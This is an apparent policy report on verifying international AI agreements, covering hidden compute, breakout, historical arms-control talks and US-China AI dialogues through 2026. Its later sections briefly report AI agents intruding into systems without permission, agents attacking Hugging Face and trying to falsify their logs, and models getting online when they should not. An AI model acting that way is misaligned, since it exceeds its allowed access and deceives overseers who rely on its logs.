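Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because of its large cooling equipment. In one small test, a program that classified satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a government hiding sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they thought the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

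Whether such a site matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a specific size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach these limits, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 40% of an H100's maximum).

| Limit on training | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
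|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

A strict limit on computing power is easy to break in secret. A looser limit gives inspectors much longer to detect a violation, but it allows more powerful models. A model slightly above a strict limit might bring only a small advantage, and going far beyond the limit would take more chips or more time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this protection to weaken because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

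### Breakout and lawful exit

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and gaining a decisive lead before others can respond. A government could do this without a hidden site by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres. Its rivals would know at once, so its head start would last only as long as they took to restart their own programmes. In the growth model used earlier, if AI doubles in capability every 7 months, a one-month head start makes a country's AI about 10% more capable than its rival's. If progress feeds on itself strongly (r = 2), the same head start makes the country's AI about five times as capable as its rival's a week before growth becomes infinite.

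As Aschenbrenner points out, cheating brings a larger advantage when few warheads are left. Deeper cuts therefore need closer monitoring, as Coe and Vaynman note. If states destroyed most advanced chips under an AI treaty, a cheater would need longer to break out, but its rivals would also need longer to respond. If states capped training but left data centres intact, both the cheater and its rivals could move quickly.

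A state may also leave an agreement lawfully. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specified the conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly covered withdrawal by individual members. An AI agreement might need clearer terms for ending, because the parties would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could pursue them again.

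A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could instead judge whether AI had become safer, but governments might disagree with its judgment and resent the loss of control. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organization set up at the start would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. Governments could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

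Finke based the four months on the fastest completion so far of a data centre for the most advanced AI. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would need to be free to respond before it was ready. But a member that planned to race could use the same clause, and the others would have only four months to prepare.

### What a leader could promise

A rival would have less to fear from falling behind if it trusted the leader not to abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. Like Mueller, they worry that fear of a decisive advantage could provoke an attack even if no such advantage is possible.

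They discuss two kinds of reassurance. Costly signals attach a penalty to breaking a promise, for example by putting a government's reputation at risk. What they call foreclosure guarantees would make it difficult or impossible for the leading country to carry out the threat. Costly signals face the commitment problem, because a penalty that looks severe today may seem trivial to a country with overwhelming power. Political leaders may also change their minds, or lose office to someone less restrained. And American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they thought the United States would gain.

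Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it and a 40% chance that the Americans would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 10%. If China half believed an American promise not to make that threat, the 40% would fall to 20% and the combined risk to 5%, which might be enough to prevent an attack.

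However, reassurance can make a government less willing to accept an agreement, because racing becomes less frightening. In the earlier calculation, a government facing a prize of 1,000 refused an agreement if it put its chance of winning above 50.5%. If a rival's promise reduces the loss from −1,000 to −200, the government refuses at anything above 17.5%. A promise that bound whichever side won would avoid this by making victory less valuable as well. If winning were worth only 200 and losing still −200, the threshold would be 52.5%, and the required chance of catching a cheat would fall from 99% to 95%.

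### Whether governments would accept inspection

A government that is sure of a decisive prize may have no interest in better verification. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that analysts should first ask why adversaries would negotiate at all. NIPP (2026), writing about arms control in general, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports verification and argues that many agreements could probably be verified even if the need arose very soon, but it also says that verification will need "substantial political will".

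The earlier calculation supports this reply, because a government that expects more from racing than from an agreement will refuse even if inspectors are certain to catch every violation. Coe and Vaynman would answer that a state confident of superiority should still prefer to get it without paying for a race. But their model assumes that both sides know how a conflict would turn out. Two governments that each expect to win disagree about that, and inspections of compliance wouldn't necessarily show which was mistaken.

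The reply is weaker on funding. Baker and colleagues suggest that charities and government research agencies could pay for much of the work, and that AI companies could try out the methods voluntarily. Even a government that rejected arms control could have a reason to pay for technology that made it easier. For example, if the US government could check how foreign customers used American chips, it might replace some export bans with narrower rules and let American companies sell more.

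Getting inspectors into a rival's data centres is hard, and a refusal to admit them doesn't reveal the motive. Iraq kept inspectors out of sensitive sites when it had no banned weapons to hide. A better way to test the motive would be to offer checks that expose very little, such as power meters or a device on a data centre's external network connection. A government that refused those too would probably be protecting its chance of winning, not just its secrets.

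## How earlier arms talks fared when a weapon looked decisive

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled the technology. The talks collapsed within the year. They are the closest precedent for negotiating over AI, because one side had a lead of unknown length and some of its officials seriously considered giving it up.

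### The Baruch Plan

According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the American offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a State Department study of March 1946. Its main authors were consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system broke down and each government seized the plants on its soil.

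Bernard Baruch, a financier, turned the report into official policy and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the authority but made the terms harder. Violators would face swift punishment that the Soviet Union could not veto in the Security Council. A survey of uranium deposits would come near the start, but the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share all its know-how only when the control system was working.

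In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch also estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized one of the authority's plants might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted no debate before punishment. Other delegates applauded the speech but privately called the clause on the veto "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

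Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, noted in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that Soviet newspapers printed most of Gromyko's speech before telling readers what Baruch had proposed.

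The order mattered because either side might abandon the agreement halfway.

| If the agreement collapsed after the first step | The United States would have | The Soviet Union would have |
|---|---|---|
| American order (survey and control first) | All its bombs, and knowledge of Soviet uranium | No bombs, and fewer secrets |
| Soviet order (ban and destruction first) | No bombs, but the knowledge to make more | No bombs, and a secret programme that nobody had inspected |

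Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of steps in the American plan for controlling atomic energy as a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could stop partway and lose little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its research, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

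The United States also kept testing atomic bombs. The navy wanted to know how warships would survive an atomic attack, and a joint task force had scheduled the first of two explosions at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific for 15 May. Truman postponed it to 1 July because of the UN talks, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), but that was still only 17 days after Baruch's speech. The second explosion was on 25 July. The other countries on the Commission sent observers. One of the two Soviet observers, who was in charge of uranium for his country's bomb project, told an American scientist that the purpose of the tests was "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were not afraid. James Conant, a senior science adviser, had argued that Moscow was more likely to agree to controls if the United States went on making bombs. There is little sign that he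 was right, but the tests may not have harmed the talks much either, since Stalin had already launched a crash programme in August 1945.

Baruch would accept almost no changes to his text. According to Time's *The Inflexibles*, he wanted it approved immediately in a report to the Security Council, and when Gromyko asked for time to think, Baruch gave him three days. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the negotiations "a debate in name only" in which neither side showed any willingness to compromise. That is slightly unfair to Moscow, because the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the proposal placed these bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the cables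 don't show that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. Two weeks earlier, a committee of the General Assembly had unanimously passed a resolution on reducing armaments in general. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had supplied much of its wording.

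### What the two governments believed about the bomb

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told Congress in January 1946 that if atomic weapons were to exist, the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most". He usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. His confidence owed a lot to an effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he kept secret from most of the people he advised, so they could hardly check his estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe credit him with convincing Truman that the American monopoly would last. Two science advisers, Conant and Vannevar Bush, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

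The monopoly was also less useful than it looked. In one plan from January 1946, military planners assumed that the air force had 196 bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Secretary of State James Byrnes had become more willing to cooperate after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with Moscow. American leaders were right that the bomb was enormously important, but many misjudged how long the United States would be the only country to have it and what they could do with it in the meantime.

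Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He was still determined to get the bomb.

Both governments ended up negotiating for reasons other than reaching an agreement. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had given up hope of one and was continuing the talks for propaganda, while Moscow wanted propaganda and information about the American programme. In October a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the plan and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The consultants who wrote the original report, by contrast, seem to have believed that their proposals could work.

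High stakes were only one reason for the plan's failure, which Zaidi and Dafoe call "overdetermined". Any inspections that could satisfy Washington would also have helped it find targets in the Soviet Union, a dilemma Coe and Vaynman later modelled. The two governments were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 hardened American opinion, which was already against sharing atomic secrets. Department of Energy historians cite September 1945 polls in which about 70% of the public, and over 90% of the members of Congress questioned, opposed sharing them. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or leaders who worried far more about an arms race.

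The same years offer a test of the theory that a declining state will attack before it loses its advantage. The American nuclear monopoly was bound to end, and several generals urged a preventive war. The board that evaluated the Bikini tests recommended that Congress give presidents the authority to wage one against countries acquiring nuclear weapons, advice that stayed secret until 1975. Truman did not attack. The public was tired of war, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the United States had few bombs, knew little about where to drop them and expected its lead to last. The overconfidence that made American leaders reluctant to compromise may also have made them less inclined to attack.

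### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Truman approved the work in January 1950. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he saw no choice. Fear of falling behind seems to have moved him more than hope of a decisive win.

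Two physicists, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 a State Department panel that Oppenheimer chaired considered a similar idea. The first full-scale American test was due in November, and some members, above all Vannevar Bush, wanted to postpone it and first ask the Soviet Union to agree that neither side would test. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it and the explosion would be too large to hide. The Soviet Union would also have gained little time by cheating, because the United States had a device almost ready. The United States already had hundreds of atomic bombs with which to retaliate.

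This looks like a good bargain for a government that mainly feared falling behind, because violations would almost certainly have been detected and breakout would have brought only a short lead. Truman's senior advisers rejected the idea in October, and nobody proposed it to Moscow. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett reportedly wanted any papers on the subject destroyed. The device exploded on 1 November with about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later, in November 1955, and the United States never turned its lead into lasting dominance.

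Washington had in effect refused to negotiate, without announcing it. It was a terrible time to approach Moscow, because American soldiers were fighting in Korea and a presidential election was due three days after the test. Stalin might well have said no. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. But Stalin died four months after the test, and his successors never had the chance to consider an offer.

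### Multiple warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), held from 1969 to 1972, produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The foreword to a study of the Baruch Plan published by the U.S. Congress in 1972 said that the agreements had limited the "quantitative deployment" of nuclear systems. The negotiators left out the most important new offensive technology, a qualitative change that allowed one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target.

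The United States gained 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher by putting three warheads instead of one on 550 Minuteman missiles. Multiple warheads also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. An attacker with one warhead on each missile would use its entire force to destroy half of the enemy's, but with ten on each, it could threaten all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles.

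The United States began flight-testing missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1968, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The Pentagon wanted them to get past Soviet missile defences and to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles. In 1970 each government proposed a ban that suited itself. The American version covered testing and deployment but required on-site inspections, which Washington had good reason to expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet version covered production and deployment but allowed tests, so Soviet engineers could have caught up while the Americans had no way to check Soviet factories. Neither government pursued a ban for long.

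These talks left out multiple-warhead missiles, which were the decisive weapon, or at least a very important one. The United States soon lost its lead in them, as the Soviet Union began deploying its own in the mid-1970s. Many of the Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more or heavier warheads than American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks for President Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of multiple warheads more carefully.

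The difficulty of verification is a serious rival explanation. Satellite images showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Still, each country could monitor the other's flight tests, so a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to verify if both had accepted it before either finished testing. By 1970 the Americans had almost finished, so a ban that would have been verifiable in 1968 had become much less useful.

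### Reykjavik

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met for two days in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to get rid of most of their long-range nuclear weapons. They agreed in outline to halve these weapons within five years. Reagan then proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and Gorbachev proposed eliminating all strategic weapons. The talks failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop a missile shield based partly in space. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of the space-based parts to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

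Nobody had built such a shield or knew whether anyone could. Reagan hoped it would make nuclear weapons obsolete, while Soviet officials feared that it might let the United States strike first and then stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan promised to share the technology. Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines, and the commitment problem made his disbelief reasonable.

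Reagan and Gorbachev both overestimated Reagan's proposed missile shield. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society found that scientists would need a decade or more of research just to learn whether the proposed beam weapons could work. The United States never deployed the system Reagan had described.

Reykjavik fits none of the three forms of non-negotiation well. Both leaders had authority, made large concessions and spent hours discussing the capability they thought decisive, but neither would give way on it. Concern about verification played some part, because Reagan wanted the shield partly as insurance against cheating and compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas. But lack of inspection was not the main problem, since Gorbachev had accepted on-site inspection in principle. The meeting was also hastily prepared, and some of Reagan's allies were alarmed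 by how much he had been ready to give up.

The negotiations that followed the summit are better evidence than the summit itself. Sakharov and other Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring a deal on missile defence before one on intermediate-range missiles, and the two leaders signed a treaty on those missiles that December. Moscow later dropped the same condition for strategic weapons, and a treaty cutting those followed in 1991. Gorbachev also needed to save money and wanted better relations with the West, so a new view of the shield was not the only cause.

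### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons without requiring inspections, partly because many of them thought they were giving up little. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after advisers told him that such weapons were unreliable in battle and added little to a nuclear arsenal.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, using an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

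Soviet motives remain unclear. Some scientists had told the leadership that new methods in biology could produce important weapons, and some officials doubted that the Americans had really ended their own programme. They had, and the Soviet programme brought no visible strategic gain. Moscow failed the last part of the definition of good faith, because it did not keep an agreement it had accepted. Washington could tolerate a treaty without inspectors because it cared little about biological weapons, but the lack of inspectors left Moscow, which cared more, free to cheat.

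### Weapons that states did limit

Battleships were the main measure of naval power when the United States invited the other naval powers to Washington in 1921. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships, some of them unfinished. The 1922 treaty largely halted battleship construction for ten years and set the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had asked for more, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for 3. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific territories.

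The stakes were high for Britain, the United States and Japan when they signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, but none of them expected a lead in battleships to be permanent. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch, so rivals would have time to respond to a breach. The treaty had no inspectors. Competition shifted to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and Japan left at the end of 1936. The admirals had also overrated the battleship, which lost its leading role to the aircraft carrier in the Second World War.

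In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, even though a working defence would have cancelled the other side's deterrent and so should have been harder to limit. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had angrily rejected the American argument for limits. By 1972 both governments doubted that existing interceptors could stop a large attack, and expected a rival to respond to defences by building more missiles. The treaty allowed each country 200 interceptors at two sites, later reduced to 100 at one. Satellites could observe the large radars and launch sites that a nationwide defence would need. The United States finished its only site in 1975 and closed it within months. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

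A 1977 agreement prohibits the hostile use of techniques that modify the environment, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The United States had seeded clouds over supply routes in Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972, with disputed results, but no government relied on such a weapon. The agreement has no inspectors and doesn't prohibit research. Because states gave up so little, the agreement is weak evidence that they can limit weapons they value.

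### Stakes or verification

| Case | What leaders believed | Were they right? | Result | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Many Americans expected a long and useful monopoly; Stalin refused to stay behind | Right about its importance, wrong about the lead | Talks for side effects | Intrusive inspection, mutual distrust, domestic politics |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Americans feared a Soviet lead | The American lead lasted three years and wasn't decisive | Open refusal in effect | Korean War, election, doubts about Stalin |
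| Multiple warheads, 1969–72 | Americans had a valuable lead | It lasted about five years | Talks that omitted the decisive part | Warheads were hard to count |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Missile defence might work | Probably not | Sincere talks, deadlocked on the shield | Hasty preparation, fear of cheating |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Americans saw little value; some Soviet officials saw more | The Soviet programme brought no visible gain | Agreement, secretly broken | No inspection |
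| Battleships, 1922 | Very important, but no permanent lead | Overrated the battleship | Agreement until 1936 | Cost, slow and visible construction |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Existing systems could not stop a large attack | Yes | Agreement until 2002 | Cost, satellite observation |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Little military value | Apparently | Agreement still in force | Few states had anything to give up |

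Leaders failed to limit the weapon in the first four cases and reached agreements in the last four. This pattern proves very little, because these are well-known cases chosen to illustrate the problem. Shuffling the eight results at random would produce it only once in 70 times, but that figure depends on how the cases are sorted. If multiple warheads belong with the weapons that looked less than decisive, the chance of a pattern this strong rises to one in 14.

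The reasoning can also be circular, because historians partly infer how much leaders valued a weapon from their refusal to give it up, and that refusal then seems to confirm that high stakes block agreement. The cases also overlap, since the same talks covered both multiple warheads and missile defences. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation and advise readers to study how decisions were made during the talks instead of relying on the outcome. For example, Groves's unchecked estimate of 20 years did visible damage, whether or not a better estimate would have produced a treaty.

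The most useful comparison is between the American and Soviet talks on missile defence in 1972 and in 1986. Inspection was, if anything, easier to arrange the second time. In 1972 both countries thought that defences would fail, and they agreed to limit them. In 1986 Reagan hoped that a new kind of defence would work, Gorbachev feared that it would, and they could not agree on limits. Personalities and technology had also changed, but problems with verification alone can't explain the different outcomes. The hydrogen bomb offers similar evidence, because the United States rejected a test ban that it could have monitored from abroad.

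Verification mattered more in other cases. The American plan of 1946 would have required inspectors to search a closed country, and satellites could not count warheads in 1970. The Soviet Union was able to break the ban on biological weapons for two decades because nobody inspected its laboratories. The battleship treaty suggests that countries can reach agreement even when the stakes are high if the weapons are easy to see and slow to build, provided that a cheat cannot win before others respond.

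In most of these disputes, leaders eventually learned that being ahead was not decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can survive an attack and retaliate. They see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI, and they expect AI agreements to be harder to verify than nuclear ones. For both reasons, the nuclear record may make agreement on AI look easier than it is.

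## What the United States and China have agreed to discuss, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the United States and China have agreed to discuss AI accidents and human control of nuclear weapons. By the American account, they have also agreed to discuss human control of other military decisions. Neither has publicly agreed to discuss how capable its AI may become. The contacts took place under two American administrations, both of which kept limits on the chips China could buy.

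### From Woodside to Peru

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times article, this was the first high-level discussion between the two countries of the dangers of AI, and Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The two presidents authorized talks between officials, which began in Geneva in May 2024.

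Those talks went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations or restrictions" on a capability as "a trap".

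A country that is behind has good reason to suspect a trap. The United States was ahead and already restricting China's supply of chips when it proposed to discuss the dangers of the technology those chips made possible. But Sullivan also gave a simpler explanation, that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed remote to them. Fear of a trap would mean that high stakes were blocking the talks, but if Chinese officials thought the danger was far-fetched, the problem was closer to a belief that little was at stake. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that leading Chinese laboratories complain of having too little computing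 power.

The Geneva meeting comes closest to negotiating for side effects, meaning for purposes other than agreement, because the Chinese delegates used talks about safety to complain about trade restrictions. They could have replied that the Americans wanted to leave out the decisive issue. Chips largely determine who can build the most capable systems, and the American delegation evidently hadn't come to bargain over them.

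In November 2024, the two presidents met again in Peru and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. These commitments differ because an AI system that sorts radar warnings or recommends targets could be part of command and control while a person still made the final decision.

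Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". But it required little of either leader, since neither would want a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. It also had no means of verification. Because it left both countries free to build whatever AI they liked, it is another case of talks that omit the decisive issue, though it may still reduce the risk of a catastrophic error.

### Why Washington lost interest and came back

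Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found its attitude "far more laissez-faire". No AI dialogue took place in 2025. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on AI governance. He attributed this to the belief that AI is a winner-takes-all race that America must win by speeding up. This lack of support amounts to open refusal for the reason the dominance doctrine would predict, although Washington never formally announced it.

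American officials were also cautious because Beijing had won concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party, both in joining the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Washington came to believe that both agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage. In April 2026 the White House also accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving them.

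Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then appeared, and people in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health services. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, American officials quietly explored reviving the emergency channel because of alarm about Mythos in both capitals, they told the Los Angeles Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was by then working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses that such models could exploit, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This may partly explain why he came to lead talks on AI safety, though he was also in charge of trade relations with China.

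Bessent said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He planned to write American "best practices" and "values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". A country that thinks its lead is safe can risk discussing accidents, and may hope to set the rules. But Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

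Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai (2026) said the meeting had helped to move AI issues into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of what the wider summit achieved. Liu found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, and she called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

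### The September agreement

The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the dialogue in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that Bessent described an emergency hotline and said the two sides wanted to agree on the main risks, such as agents that escape control. Xi arrived in Washington a few days later, and at the end of his visit each government published its version of what the leaders had agreed.

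| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Emergency contact | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
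| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The American wording comes from Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two versions are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*) and kept writing "AI". Washington's "super intelligence" can therefore mean any AI, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not be about superintelligence.

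Both governments promised to exchange views but did not promise to negotiate limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". As Xi left for home, Trump said America would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted America to slow down because China was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. He put the American lead at one to two years, while outside analysts estimate six or seven months. In the terms used here, these talks omit the decisive part, and Trump was open about what he was leaving out.

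### What an incident channel would have to do

Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also describes what each side would tell the other as unclear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in the other country without permission. This worry is realistic given the attack on Hugging Face and Australia's report that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

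Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. He thinks the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and each employ technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

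A phone call alone may not reassure anyone, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that an intrusion by American agents was deliberate. If Washington would deny it either way, a denial leaves that estimate at 10%. Now suppose Washington could supply convincing technical logs 80% of the time if the intrusion was an accident, but could fake them only 10% of the time if it was deliberate. Receiving logs would then lower Beijing's estimate to about 1%, and not receiving them would raise it to about 33%.

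However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs, so a developer might hand over false records in good faith. Accurate logs could also show a rival how an advanced system works. Triolo says how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The inspectors discussed earlier face the same difficulty. A government that thinks its best models will decide the contest may therefore hold back evidence even when it would like to clear up an accident.

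### What China has asked for

China says it wants AI governed internationally. In the summer, Xi called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. These measures wouldn't necessarily slow AI development, and Chinese state media attacked Amodei's proposal to slow it.

More detailed ideas appeared in October in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue will discuss in November"). Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, and it cited people close to the Chinese negotiators. They hoped to make progress in three areas:

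- **Grading risks.** The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour mean that a model is seriously out of control.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.
- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

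The second proposal is more demanding than anything Washington has published, because it would impose consequences for failing to report. It is also a striking change from Geneva, where Chinese delegates had treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem. By October 2026, people on the Chinese side were citing models that escape control as the reason for reporting rules.

Beijing may have changed its mind because the danger had become real. The subject had also become more convenient for Beijing, since most known incidents involved American companies. But reporting rules would apply to Chinese companies too. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) describes agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent that sought information from a map application. Tencent said it had found no sign of deliberate targeting. The article also reports American security firms' claims that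 models from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had found ways to get online when they shouldn't have. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", so a duty to report would require a concession from Beijing as well.

The third proposal was the hardest for Washington to accept, because Kratsios had rejected anything resembling global governance a few weeks earlier. China would gain from a wider forum in which many countries shared its complaints about American dominance, but its interest could still be sincere.

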